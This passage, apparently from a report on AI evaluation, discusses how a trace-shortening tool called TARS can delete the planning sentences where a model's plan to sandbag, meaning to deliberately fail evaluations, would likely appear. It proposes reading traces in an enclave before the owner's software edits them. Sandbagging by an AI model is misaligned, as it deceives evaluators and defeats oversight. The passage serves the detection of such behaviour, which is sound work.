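Removing sentences can also destroy evidence that the model is sandbagging without its owner's knowledge. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its strategy may be easier to catch than the models their red team trained. A plan to fail would probably appear in one of the planning sentences that TARS deletes early. An evaluator who wants to look for such plans should have a program read the traces inside the enclave before the owner's software edits them.
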